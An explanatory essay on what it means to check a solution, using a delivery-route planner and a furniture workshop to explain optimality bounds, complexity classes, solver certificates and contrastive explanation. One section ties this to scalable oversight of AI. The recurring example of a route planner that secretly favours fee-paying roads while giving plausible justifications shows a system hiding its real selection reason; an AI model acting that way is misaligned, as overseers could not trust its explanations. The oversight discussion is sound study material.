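# Understanding a solution and understanding why it was chosen over the alternatives

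## Four questions to ask about an answer

A person who gets an answer from a computer system, such as a delivery route, a chess move or a mathematical proof, may be able to follow it and confirm that it does what they asked for. They may still not know whether a better answer exists or what led the system to give this one. Each of these four kinds of understanding requires different evidence. These differences matter for ordinary software, and they matter more for artificial intelligence (AI), because people have begun to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task.

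A delivery round is enough to show the differences. A van must call at 20 stops, counting the depot where its loop starts and ends, and must drive less than 200 km. Route-planning software proposes a tour of 187 km. The dispatcher who receives it can ask:

1. What is the tour?
2. Does it meet the limit?
3. Is any other tour shorter?
4. Why did the planner pick this one?

The dispatcher learns what the tour is by reading the list of stops in order, perhaps with a map. She learns whether it meets the limit by adding up twenty distances and comparing the sum with 200. An answer that meets every stated requirement is a *feasible solution*, whether or not a better one exists. Only stated requirements count, so if the van is too tall for a certain bridge and nobody told the planner, a tour under that bridge is still feasible even though the van can't complete it.

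Asking whether any other tour is shorter means comparing tours by some measure. The *objective* is the stated measure that ranks feasible solutions; here it is total length, and less is better. An *optimality claim* is the claim that no feasible solution scores better on the objective. Mathematicians call the search for the shortest loop through a set of places the travelling salesman problem, or TSP, and they are strict about what counts as solving it. The University of Waterloo, whose researchers hold several records for large tours, counts the problem as solved only when the solver knows that no better tour is possible, even if the tour found beats all earlier ones.

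The last question is what caused the planner to pick this answer. It may have looked for short tours, and it may also have favoured roads that earn its owner money. That cause is the *selection reason*. A *justification*, by contrast, is a reason why the answer is good or better than others, regardless of who found it or how.

### A short route chosen for the fees

Suppose the planner's owner earns a fee whenever a van uses a certain toll road, and the software ranks tours by the fees they bring in. This morning the tour with the highest fees happens also to be the shortest. A mathematician could correctly prove to the dispatcher that no shorter tour exists, but the proof wouldn't explain why the planner picked that tour. The dispatcher loses nothing today. Tomorrow the addresses change, and the tour with the highest fees may be 199 km long when a 170 km tour is available. She will have had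 no warning, because the proof covered only today's tour and didn't reveal that fees affect every tour the planner proposes.

A dispatcher can also know exactly why a planner picked a tour without knowing whether it is the shortest. If the planner always sends the van to the nearest stop it has not yet visited, she can remember the rule and retrace every choice. But she has some reason to doubt that the tour is the shortest, since the rule tends to leave a few scattered stops that require a long drive at the end. Even a planner that searches for short tours may have picked this one only because it was the shortest it found in ten seconds. That explanation would be true, but it is much weaker than a claim that the tour is optimal.

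When a system explains itself, it is easy to confuse a justification with the selection reason. Suppose the planner prints a message that the route avoids roadworks on the ring road. If the route does avoid them, the dispatcher has a justification. The message is a *faithful explanation*, one that states the real selection reason, only if the planner chose the route because of the roadworks. To find out, someone has to examine the planner rather than the roads, for example by reading its code or by setting the fees to zero and seeing whether the tour changes.

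People also tend to ask "why?" with a particular alternative in mind, called the *foil*. The driver wants to know why the van goes to the school before the bakery and not the other way round. A *contrastive explanation* says why the planner took one option and not the foil, and philosophers and computer scientists have developed theories of such explanations. The driver's question is ambiguous. "Because going to the bakery first makes the tour 191 km" justifies the order of the stops, while "Because the road past the school pays a fee" gives the selection reason. Even a satisfactory answer of the first kind rules out only one of a very large number of alternatives.

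### One addition against sixty million billion tours

A van that starts and ends at the depot can visit the other 19 stops in 19! orders (19 × 18 × 17 × ... × 1). If every road is equally long in both directions, that count includes each loop twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 different tours, or about 6.08 × 10^16. A computer that measured a billion tours per second would need nearly two years to measure them all.

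Write T for the planner's tour and L(T) for its length. That the tour meets the limit is then a statement about T alone:

L(T) < 200.

That no tour is shorter is a statement about every tour T′ on the map:

for all T′, L(T′) ≥ L(T).

The denial of an "all" statement is a "some" statement, in this case:

there is a T′ such that L(T′) < L(T).

The lopsidedness comes from that change of quantifier. One tour of 186 km refutes the optimality claim, and adding up its length is enough to show this, but no single tour can prove the claim. A dispatcher who tries a thousand alternatives and finds them all longer has checked about one tour in sixty trillion. Her failure to find a shorter one is some evidence for the claim, but how much depends on how well she searches.

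A claim about all tours can still have a short proof if one argument covers every tour, without listing them. Every tour uses two roads at each stop, one in and one out. Together, those roads are at least as long as the two shortest roads that meet at the stop. Adding up these minimum lengths for all 20 stops and halving the total gives a length that no tour can be shorter than. The total is halved because each road in a tour joins two stops and is counted twice. If the result is 171 km, every tour is at least 171 km long.

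The 171 km is a *bound*, a proved limit on how good any solution can be. The difference between the bound and the solution in hand, here 16 km, is the *optimality gap*. The dispatcher still doesn't know whether 187 km is the best possible, but she knows it is at most 16 km worse than the best, which may be all she needs. Practitioners often stop at this point too, though with a much smaller gap. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, for example, presents a standing challenge to find the shortest tour through places all over the world. Its bound shows that the best tour found by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum.

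If the sum had come to 187, the gap would have been zero, which would have proved the optimality claim. The list of road lengths behind the sum would then have been a *certificate*, extra information that lets a simple checker confirm a claim without trusting the system that made it. Sums this crude almost never close the gap on a real map. Optimisation solvers use far sharper methods to produce bounds and certificates, but the principle is the same.

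### NP, coNP and DP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how the effort of solving them grows with their size, makes the asymmetry precise. It deals mostly with yes-or-no questions. It counts a method as efficient if it runs in *polynomial* time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³ for n stops. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

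The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, where short and quick again mean polynomial. The standard example is "does this map have a tour of length at most v?" The survey *Operational Research* (2023) notes that the certificate is simply such a tour. Finding one may be hard, but checking it only requires adding up the distances. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this tour the shortest?" belongs to coNP because a shorter tour quickly proves that the answer is no. The *complete* problems in either class are the hardest, in the sense that an efficient method for one would yield an efficient method for every problem in the class.

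People often say that the TSP is NP-complete, and so hard to solve and easy to check. That is true of the version with a threshold. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) observes that researchers usually turn optimisation problems into yes-or-no form in just this way, by asking whether some value is attainable, and argues that verifying the optimal value would be the more natural question. The choice of version changes the answer, as De Biasi (2014), in *Minimal TSP Tour is coNP-Complete*, sets out:

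| Question about the delivery map | In symbols | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|
| Is this tour under 200 km? | L(T) < 200 | one addition |
| Does some tour measure at most 187 km? | for some T′, L(T′) ≤ 187 | NP-complete |
| Is this tour the shortest? | for all T′, L(T′) ≥ L(T) | coNP-complete |
| Is the shortest length exactly 187 km? | both of the above, with L(T) = 187 | DP-complete |

The entry for the exact length goes back to *The complexity of facets (and some facets of complexity)* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1984), which introduced the class DP for questions that require both an NP condition and a coNP condition to hold. The shortest length is exactly 187 km if some tour is that short and none is shorter. The D stands for "difference", as Borchmann (2016) explains in *Advanced Topics in Complexity Theory*, because every such problem is one NP problem with another NP problem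 taken away from it. In the example, if all distances are whole kilometres, the answer to "is there a tour of at most this length?" must be yes at 187 and no at 186.

Nobody knows how to guarantee a short certificate for either a "yes" or a "no" answer to a DP-complete question. As far as anyone knows, this makes such questions harder to certify than those in the overlap of NP and coNP, where both answers have short certificates. Suppose someone wrongly claims that the optimum is exactly 187 km. If the true optimum is 180 km, showing a tour of that length refutes the claim. If it is 195 km, refuting the claim requires proving that no tour is 187 km or shorter, which is again the hard kind of claim.

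The dispatcher is slightly better off than that, because she has a tour of 187 km. It settles the NP half of the exact-length question and leaves the coNP half, which is whether this tour is the shortest. Christos Papadimitriou and Kenneth Steiglitz proved that problem coNP-complete in the 1970s, and De Biasi gives another proof, which shows why even an excellent tour is no help in general. From a logical formula he constructs a map with one obvious tour. Every road on that tour has length 1 except one of length 2, so with n stops its length is n + 1. A tour of length n exists exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes the formula true. Anyone who could always tell whether the obvious tour is the shortest could therefore tell whether any formula of this kind can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem.

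A proof that a tour is optimal also leaves open whether other tours tie with it. If two tours both measure 187 km, the objective cannot explain the choice between them, and a planner who profits from toll fees can choose the tour that brings in more without adding any distance. Ruling out a tie is harder still, at least in theory. *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in OT*, a paper on a theory of grammar that borrows these tools, cites Papadimitriou's result that deciding whether the optimal tour is unique is complete for a class that contains NP, coNP and DP.

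No one knows how deep the asymmetry goes. If P equalled NP, every question in the table could be answered efficiently, and nobody would need a certificate of optimality because anyone could recompute the answer. If NP and coNP differ, as most specialists expect, then for some maps there is no short certificate that a tour is the shortest. No one has proved either possibility. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described P versus NP on 3 December 2026 as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

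In late October Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that any method for a basic logic problem must, at worst, take time exponential in the number of variables. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation within a month. On 23 November both companies proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, compared with 97% before the October refutation and 95% after it. None of this changes any entry in the table.

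### What the worst case leaves out

Completeness results describe the hardest maps as the number of stops grows without limit. De Biasi's maps are hard because he builds logical formulas into them, and a town's streets don't contain such formulas. More generally, Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers work well on the problems people care about.

With 20 stops, the theory hardly matters in practice. A method developed in the 1960s by Richard Bellman, and independently by Michael Held and Richard Karp, finds the shortest tour without listing every tour. For every set of stops and every stop in that set, it records only the shortest way to leave the depot, visit the whole set and finish at that stop. If two partial routes cover the same stops and end in the same place, the longer one can't be part of a better tour, so the method drops it and all its continuations. *TSP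 Escapes the O(2^n n^2) Curse* (Stoian, 2024) gives the method's running time as on the order of 2^n × n² steps. For 20 stops that is about 4 × 10^8 steps, which take a laptop seconds. The dispatcher can therefore check whether her route is optimal before the van is loaded, provided she has a program she trusts.

Newspapers regularly confuse the time needed to check every possible answer with the time needed to find the best one. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* disputes a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That figure is about right for a computer that tries every tour one by one, but nobody who solves these problems does that. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer solved a tour of 383 Korean mountain peaks in 0.88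 seconds.

The tour of 81,998 bars, the largest road-map problem anyone has solved to proven optimality, shows that finding the best answer is different from knowing it is the best. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun received the table of walking times on 10 December 2024 and had a good tour within an hour. The next day he had one of 15,386,177 seconds, a little over 178 days on foot, and by 14 December three independent runs of his program had reached that same length. The team was confident that this was very close to the optimum, partly because Helsgaun's earlier tour of 40,426 Japanese shops had turned out to be the shortest possible. It took another two months to prove that no shorter tour of the bars exists, and the whole computation used roughly 44 years of processor time.

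The project's use of two programs is also relevant to the dispatcher's last question. Helsgaun's program, which searches for good tours by improving and merging them, found the tour. A different program, Concorde, proved that no shorter tour exists. The proof would be equally valid if the tour had come from other software or a lucky guess, and it contains no information about how Helsgaun's program found the tour.

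Checking such a proof can take far less computing time than producing it. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) published a certificate for a tour whose solution had taken more than 136 years of processor time. The file is 32.2 megabytes, and a checking program of 6,646 lines confirms it in about 569 hours, or 24 days. That is still much more work than adding up twenty numbers, and reading the certificate will not give anyone an intuitive sense of why the tour is best. But a sceptic with one computer can verify the claim without trusting the people who made it.

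We can't conclude that real problems are always of this kind. The Korean proof split the problem into 2,121 subproblems, while the proof for a smaller tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments had needed 386,025. The Waterloo team changed its methods between the two, and says the new methods may have done well on the Korean problem only by luck. Nobody can yet predict from a large map how long its certificate will be.

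### Judging work that one could not have done

The dispatcher is an *overseer*, the person (with or without AI help) who judges a system's answers or actions. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of judging AI work that remain effective when the AI is more capable than the unaided judge. Much of the hope for these methods rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than generating it. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety, says the methods are viable only if this is true, and gives Sudoku and P versus NP as examples.

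The delivery tour shows when that idea holds. Checking that an answer works is easy, but checking that nothing better exists, or that nothing is wrong, may not be. The same chapter gives the example of software security, where an attacker needs only one hole but the person checking must make sure there are none. One counterexample would refute "this program has no hole" or "no tour is shorter", but any number of failed attempts to find one would not prove either claim. Some proposals for scalable oversight, including debate between rival AI systems, try to exploit this by having a second system look for the counterexample and a human check it.

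The time it takes to understand an answer matters as well as the difficulty. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central case is a large number of actions, each of which humans could eventually understand, but not all in the time they have. It treats this case as more central than an action too subtle for any human to ever understand. A dispatcher with one van can commission a proof that its route is optimal. If she has a thousand vans and a minute for each, she only has time to add up the distances.

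In the discussion below that essay, a commenter asked whether understanding an AI's work on a problem means knowing the best answer to it. The reply was that the human need only understand the problem well enough to know how good the AI's answer was. Someone who has a bound and a small gap for a tour is in that position, and it is often a comfortable one. Another participant said that a judge of a maze-solving AI could look at where it ends up and the path cost, since nobody cares about the particular turns and they are unlikely to have harmful side effects. In the toll road example, somebody does care about the turns, and a dispatcher who looks only at the length will pass every tour under 200 km, including those that the fee has made longer.

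## How optimisation solvers prove that nothing better exists

An optimisation solver is a program that takes a list of requirements and an objective, then searches for the best solution that meets the requirements. Railways, power companies and warehouses use solvers every day. While searching for better solutions, a solver also tightens a bound on how good any solution could be. When the value of the best solution found equals that bound, the solver has proved that no better solution exists. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows where the bounds come from.

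### A workshop with 24 hours and 6 litres of varnish

A workshop makes tables and garden benches. Each table takes 6 hours of labour and 1 litre of varnish, and each bench takes 4 hours and 2 litres. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 litres. A table earns 5 and a bench earns 4, in hundreds of dollars. With x tables and y benches, the task is to maximise the profit

5x + 4y

within the two limits

6x + 4y ≤ 24 (labour)

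x + 2y ≤ 6 (varnish)

where x and y are whole numbers and not negative.

Four tables and no benches, written (4, 0), use up the labour and earn 20. Only 13 plans are feasible, so a patient person could list them all and see that 20 is the most any of them earns. Nobody could do that for a factory with hundreds of products, but a bound needs no list, as with the delivery tours. Multiply the labour limit by 0.75 and the varnish limit by 0.5:

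4.5x + 3y ≤ 18

0.5x + y ≤ 3

Adding the two lines gives

5x + 4y ≤ 21.

The left side equals the profit. Any plan that satisfies both limits also satisfies their weighted sum, so no plan earns more than 21. The optimality gap of (4, 0) is now 1.

### Duality and shadow prices

The multipliers 0.75 and 0.5 may look like a lucky guess. In fact many pairs would have given some bound. Call the multipliers u and v. They must not be negative, and the weighted sum has to cover what each product earns, which means 6u + v ≥ 5 for tables and 4u + 2v ≥ 4 for benches. Whenever both conditions hold,

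5x + 4y ≤ (6u + v)x + (4u + 2v)y = u(6x + 4y) + v(x + 2y) ≤ 24u + 6v.

So 24u + 6v is a bound on the profit. To find the tightest bound, we minimise 24u + 6v subject to the two conditions. This is another optimisation problem, called the *dual* of the original. Its solution is u = 0.75 and v = 0.5.

If the workshop could make fractions of a table or bench, its problem would be a *linear program*, which has a linear objective, linear limits and no whole-number requirement. The best fractional plan is 3 tables and 1.5 benches, which earns 21. By the duality theorem, if a linear program has a best plan, the tightest bound equals that plan's value. A plan and a matching list of multipliers are therefore enough to prove that the plan is optimal, and checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

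The multipliers can prove a bound without being the best ones. Using 0.76 instead of 0.75, for example, still gives a valid bound of 21.24. A solver can therefore use fast, slightly inaccurate arithmetic to find multipliers, as long as someone then calculates exactly what bound they prove.

Economists call these numbers *shadow prices*. If an hour of labour is worth 0.75 and a litre of varnish is worth 0.5, the labour and varnish in a table are worth 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, which is what the table earns. For a bench they are worth 3 + 1 = 4, which is also what it earns. One more hour would raise the best fractional profit by 0.75, and one more litre by 0.5. A manager can use these figures as reasons, because they indicate which limit holds the profit down and how much it would be worth paying to relax it.

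They are reasons for the fractional plan, though, and the workshop can't sell half a bench. The plan (4, 0) leaves 2 litres of varnish unused, so a seventh litre would add no profit, despite its shadow price of 0.5. The first three extra hours of labour would add none either. The fourth would allow 4 tables and 1 bench, raising profit from 20 to 24. At labour's shadow price, those four hours would add 3 to profit, spread evenly, but they actually add 4, all in the last hour.

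### Branch and bound

Better multipliers can't remove the last unit of the gap, because a fractional plan earns 21. The proof also has to use the whole-number requirement. The fractional plan contains 1.5 benches, but any whole-number plan has either at most 1 bench or at least 2, so the solver splits the problem into those two cases.

Suppose first that y ≤ 1. Adding 5/6 of the labour limit to 2/3 of this new limit gives 5x + 4y ≤ 20.67. The profit must be a whole number because tables and benches are made in whole numbers, so it can be at most 20.

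Now suppose that y ≥ 2. Multiplying the varnish limit by 5 gives 5x + 10y ≤ 30. Since 6y is at least 12, 5x + 4y is at most 30 − 12 = 18.

Every plan falls under one of the two cases, so no plan earns more than 20. The plan (4, 0) earns 20, so the gap is zero.

Nearly all solvers for problems that require whole-number answers are built on *branch and bound*. The solver ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program. It then picks a quantity that came out fractional, splits the problem in two around that value, and repeats the procedure on each part. It keeps the best whole-number plan found so far and discards any branch whose bound shows that it can't contain a better one. In the worst case there are too many branches for any computer to search, but in practice solvers often discard large branches early.

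Solvers also add *cutting planes*, extra limits that exclude some fractional plans but no whole ones. In the workshop example, adding an eighth of the labour limit to a quarter of the varnish limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y must be whole, x + y ≤ 4, which means the workshop can't make more than four pieces of furniture. Adding half the labour limit to twice this new limit gives 5x + 4y ≤ 20, a second proof of the same claim that doesn't require splitting the problem into cases.

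Finding the best plan can take more branching than proving it is the best. In the case y ≤ 1, the best fractional plan has 3⅓ tables, so a solver that relies on branching alone must split again, into cases with at most 3 tables and at least 4, before it finds (4, 0). Someone who already has (4, 0) can skip that split.

### Programs that return their own evidence

A sceptic can check the workshop proof without knowing how anyone found it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that software for complex tasks should always work this way. An ordinary program returns only an output, which the user has to trust. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a certificate, which the paper calls a witness. A separate checker takes the input, output and witness, and accepts only if the witness proves that the output is correct for that input.

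One of their examples amounts to seating guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. The witness is the seating plan if one exists, and otherwise a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, so the tables alternate, and because the number of guests is odd, the last guest ends up at the same table as the first, although they have quarrelled. The host has to understand this argument, but not why such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible, or how the program found it.

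McConnell and colleagues insist that the checking program be simple and that the user be able to see easily why the witness proves the output. She can then rely on algorithms that she could never follow. If a check fails, she rejects the output, though she doesn't learn whether the output or only the witness is wrong. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and they prove that one can turn any program into a certifying one, in a weak sense, with little loss of speed. However, the construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, and people who want a certificate usually want it because they have no such proof.

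### A certificate line by line

For a linear program, the multipliers are the witness. The choice of witness was less obvious for integer programs, which require whole-number quantities, and mixed-integer programs, which require only some quantities to be whole. Solvers for these problems run to several hundred thousand lines of code and combine dozens of techniques. A checker that handled every technique would be nearly as complicated as the solver. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) reports that the best many people could do at the time was to run several solvers and see whether the answers agreed.

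Their answer was a file format called VIPR, after the initials of the paper's title. A VIPR file records the problem, the solution, the bounds to be proved, and then a list of statements, each with a reason that refers only to earlier lines. For the workshop, the list could look like this, with L for the labour limit and V for the varnish limit:

| Line | Statement | Reason | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
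| 1 | y ≤ 1 | assume | 1 |
| 2 | 5x + 4y ≤ 20⅔ | 5/6 × L + 2/3 × line 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5x + 4y ≤ 20 | round line 2 down | 1 |
| 4 | y ≥ 2 | assume | 4 |
| 5 | 5x + 4y ≤ 18 | 5 × V − 6 × line 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5x + 4y ≤ 20 | unsplit lines 3 and 5 on lines 1 and 4 | nothing |

Nearly every line of the proof is one of four kinds. A line may be a weighted sum of earlier lines, round a limit if the left side can only take whole values, or introduce an assumption. It may also *unsplit*, which means that if a statement holds under each of two assumptions, and every whole-number plan satisfies one of the two, the statement holds without them.

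The checker goes down the list once. At line 2 it multiplies, adds and compares. At line 6 it confirms that "at most 1" and "at least 2" cover every whole number, and that both cases give a profit of at most 20. At the end it confirms that the last line depends on no assumption and that (4, 0) respects the original limits and earns 20. The checker doesn't have to implement branch and bound, because the format flattens the tree of cases into a list. The cutting-plane proof would be a shorter file, and the checker would accept that too.

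The certificate doesn't have to preserve the solver's search. Cheung and colleagues wrote a program that deletes lines the conclusion doesn't depend on. On one test problem, it shrank a certificate from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes. The solver had reached the best possible bound before the first split and searched the later branches only to find a plan that matched it, so almost none of the search was needed to prove that the plan was the best.

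### What certificates cost in SCIP 10.0

SCIP is a widely used open-source solver. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) presents the first release that lets users solve mixed-integer linear programs in exact arithmetic, with no rounding errors, and write a VIPR certificate along the way. It reports that writing and checking the certificate adds at most as much time as solving the problem takes.

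*Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (Eifler and Gleixner, 2023) gives more detailed measurements, from an earlier exact version of SCIP on 49 benchmark problems. Writing certificates raised the average solving time by 47.1%, from 621.5 to 914.4 seconds. Completing the files took another 26 seconds and checking them took 40, for a total increase of 57.7%. Checking was therefore more than twenty times faster than solving, and most of the added time came from the solver's record-keeping. However, the solver could finish all of these problems within two hours. In the 2017 experiments by Cheung and colleagues, 17 of 107 problems hit a 10-gigabyte limit on the certificate file before the solver finished.

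Exact arithmetic slows a solver far more than producing the certificate does. In tests that Hojny and colleagues report, at least one version of SCIP finished 350 runs within two hours. The ordinary version, which rounds, finished 342 of them and the exact version finished 161. The exact version was about ten times slower overall. Much of the slowdown arises because some techniques have not yet been adapted to exact arithmetic. Compared with an ordinary version without those techniques, the exact version is only three to four times slower. Researchers have been gradually closing this part of the gap. Exact cutting planes reduced solving time by 26.8% in Eifler and Gleixner's tests. Borst, Eifler and Gleixner (2024) reduced it by another 23% in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver*, partly by letting the solver turn the multipliers that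 ruled out one branch into a new limit that can rule out others.

A certificate also means that users must trust the checker instead of the solver, and the checker can have faults too. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) forged a certificate that the standard VIPR checker accepted. The problem was to maximise the sum of two whole numbers, each 0 or 1, so the best value is 2. The forged file gave the solution (0, 1), whose sum is 1, and cited it as proof that no sum exceeds 1. VIPR lets a line in a certificate cite a known solution, but a known solution proves only that the best value is at least that good. Wood and colleagues think an established solver is unlikely to write such a file, and they built a stricter checker whose rules they verified formally.

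Besides the standard checker, SCIP users can now use one that its developers proved correct in HOL4, a program for machine-checked mathematics. It is part of CakeML, a project for building verified software. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes such checkers as "covering the last mile in trustworthy automated reasoning".

A more serious gap is that SCIP's certificate doesn't cover *presolving*, the stage before the main search when the solver simplifies the problem by dropping redundant limits, fixing quantities whose value seems forced, and merging others. The certificate proves optimality only for the simplified problem, though SCIP also checks that the final solution is feasible in the original one. Suppose a faulty presolving step wrongly limited the workshop to 3 tables. The solver would return 3 tables and 1 bench, which earn 19. The certificate would correctly prove that 19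 is the best for the simplified problem, and the plan would pass the check against the original limits, even though 4 tables and no benches would earn 20.

Separate tools can certify presolving for problems in which every quantity is 0 or 1 and the data are whole numbers. Oertel's thesis develops certificates for these problems, together with a formally verified checker. Other common techniques don't fit VIPR either, because its rules only allow statements that hold for every feasible plan. If a firm has two identical vans, for instance, swapping them in any schedule gives an equally good one, and a fast solver discards one of the two. *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* (van Doornmalen, Eifler and colleagues, 2023) shows how to certify such steps. Without a safeguard, one step could remove schedule A because B is just as good, and a later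 step could remove B because A is just as good. The system prevents this by fixing an order among the solutions and requiring every removal to follow it.

### The proof for 85,900 cities

The proof that a tour through 85,900 cities is the shortest has the same parts as the workshop proof. Applegate and colleagues store the tour, a tree of cases that together include every possible tour, and a list of multipliers for each final case. The limits include the basic rule that a tour uses two roads at every city, plus 18,312 further inequalities that hold for every tour. Before the first split, the multipliers give a lower bound of about 142,381,678 units. The stored tour measures 142,382,641, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent longer. To close this gap, it is enough to show that each final case in the tree has a bound above 142,382,640, because all distances are whole numbers.

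Checking this 32.2-megabyte proof takes 569 hours, but adding up the bounds in the final cases takes only 70 seconds of that. Nearly all the rest is spent confirming that 826 inequalities, which match no known pattern, hold for every tour. The checker has to solve a smaller travelling salesman problem for each inequality, and the longest took almost 40 hours. Applegate and colleagues could have shortened the check by storing more proofs, but the file would have been much larger.

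In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson published the shortest tour through 49 American cities. One figure showed the tour, and another showed the proof that it is optimal, which a reader could check by hand. The proof relies on multipliers, and what a reader can learn from a proof of this kind depends on its size.

### What the reader of a certificate has learned

A short certificate can explain why nothing better exists. The workshop's owner can remember that she can make at most four pieces and that tables earn more per piece, and she could use this to predict what will happen if the price of benches rises. The multipliers for tours can be drawn as circles around the cities, with no two circles overlapping. A tour has to travel from the edge of each circle to the city at its centre and back out, so its length is at least twice the sum of the radii. The picture shows why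 tours can't be arbitrarily short and where on the map the unavoidable distance lies.

Nobody gets this from millions of lines of cases. A reader of a long VIPR file can understand each rule and see why any list that follows the rules must end in a true statement. That meets McConnell and colleagues' demand that the user see why a witness proves the output. She then understands why certificates of this kind are convincing, but not what about her own problem makes 20, or 142,382,641, the limit. If one number in the problem changes, she can't tell whether the conclusion still holds. Some lists may hide a short argument that nobody has spotted, as the six-line proof above hides the four-piece rule, but for others there may be no short argument to find.

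Neither kind of certificate gives the reason a solution was selected, but either can limit how much that reason matters in a given case. In the workshop, (4, 0) is the only plan that earns 20, so a solver with a hidden preference for benches couldn't have returned a different plan with a valid proof that it was the best. The preference can affect the result only when more than one plan is consistent with the certificate.

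### Rounding errors and early stopping

Almost all solvers in everyday use rely on floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits of each number and rounds off the rest. Suppose the best plan so far earns 19, and the true bound for a remaining branch is exactly 20. If the computed bound is 19.9999999, rounding it down to a whole number gives 19, and the solver discards the branch that contains (4, 0). Solvers guard against this with tolerances, and would treat 19.9999999 as 20. But with tolerances, solvers can accept plans that slightly break a limit, and rounding errors sometimes exceed the tolerances. On some of the benchmark problems that Eifler and Gleixner used, the exact and ordinary versions of SCIP gave different answers.

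How much this matters depends on the use. A delivery company loses little if its supposedly optimal route is a metre too long. Eifler and Gleixner consider ordinary arithmetic completely sufficient for most applications, especially in industry, but they make exceptions for mathematical conjectures and for work such as checking the design of computer chips, where a claim that no solution exists has to be strictly true.

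Many solvers also report success before the gap is zero. In their tests on nonlinear problems, Hojny and colleagues count a problem as solved once the relative gap falls to one in ten thousand, or a hundred dollars on a plan worth a million. Users often stop much earlier, when time runs out. The result can still come with a proof, because a VIPR certificate can show that the optimum lies within a range as well as that it has a certain value. But users can be misled if they are told that a solution is "optimal" without being told the gap.

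A gap also leaves the system some leeway. The dispatcher's 187 km tour came with a bound of 171 km. If the true optimum is 171 km, the planner could have added up to 16 km to use roads that pay its owner a fee, and the bound would not have revealed it. Requiring a smaller gap limits the possible detour, whatever the reason for it.

### Ties, and wishes the objective leaves out

A gap of zero doesn't single out one plan when several tie. If benches earned 5 instead of 4, the workshop could earn 20 with 4 tables, with 3 tables and 1 bench, or with 2 of each. All three plans are provably optimal because the workshop can make at most four pieces, but the first takes 24 hours of labour and the last only 20. Which one the solver returns may depend on the order in which someone typed in the products or on a random seed. The owner can't learn from the certificate why she got 4 tables, and there may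 be no reason that she would recognise as one.

The certificate also proves the plan optimal only for the problem as stated. The plan (4, 0) contains no benches. If the workshop has a regular customer who buys one every month, and nobody included that customer in the objective or the limits, the plan is a poor one even though every line of the proof is correct. The owner can see exactly what the solver maximised in the problem statement at the top of a VIPR file, but she has to notice for herself what is missing. If she then re-solves the problem with at least one bench required, she will find that keeping the customer costs 1, or a hundred dollars.

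## Answering "why this plan rather than that one?"

The workshop's owner has a proof that no plan earns more than making 4 tables and no benches, but she may still ask, "Why no benches?" Repeating the proof won't help her, because she had some plan with benches in mind and wants to know what is wrong with it.

### The alternatives behind a why-question

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the set of alternatives behind a why-question its *contrast class*. "Why four tables?" can mean four tables rather than three, tables rather than benches, or tables rather than chairs. Each version has a different answer. A fourth table earns another 5, a table earns more than a bench, and the solver's model doesn't include chairs. People can also answer the wrong version. The bank robber Willie Sutton reportedly said he robbed banks because that's where the money is,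 which explains why he preferred banks to other targets but not why he robbed anyone. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) takes the Sutton example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel.

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P and point out that nothing corresponding happened in the case of Q. In the delivery example, the fee earned by taking the road past the school is such a cause, as long as taking the road past the bakery earns none. The need to visit both places doesn't explain the choice, since it would have applied either way. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) note Lipton's point that contrastive questions are easier to answer because nobody has to find every cause of the event. They call the contrastive form of why-questions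 perhaps the most important result that AI researchers can take from the social sciences. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) started a line of research on the subject, and his *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) restated Lipton's condition for structural causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how variables depend on each other.

Lipton's condition requires causes, so a full answer would give the reason the plan was selected. Researchers who study planning software mostly answer a different question, "why is A better than some alternatives?", which calls for a justification. Krarup and colleagues cite van Fraassen for the view that a why-question can have this meaning.

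### Turning the foil into a constraint

One way to answer the owner is to add her foil to the problem as an extra limit, solve it again and compare the two plans. Here the limit is y ≥ 1, which lowers the best profit from 20 to 19, because giving up a table loses 5 and the bench adds only 4. She can't make the bench and keep the fourth table, because that would take 28 hours of labour and she has 24.

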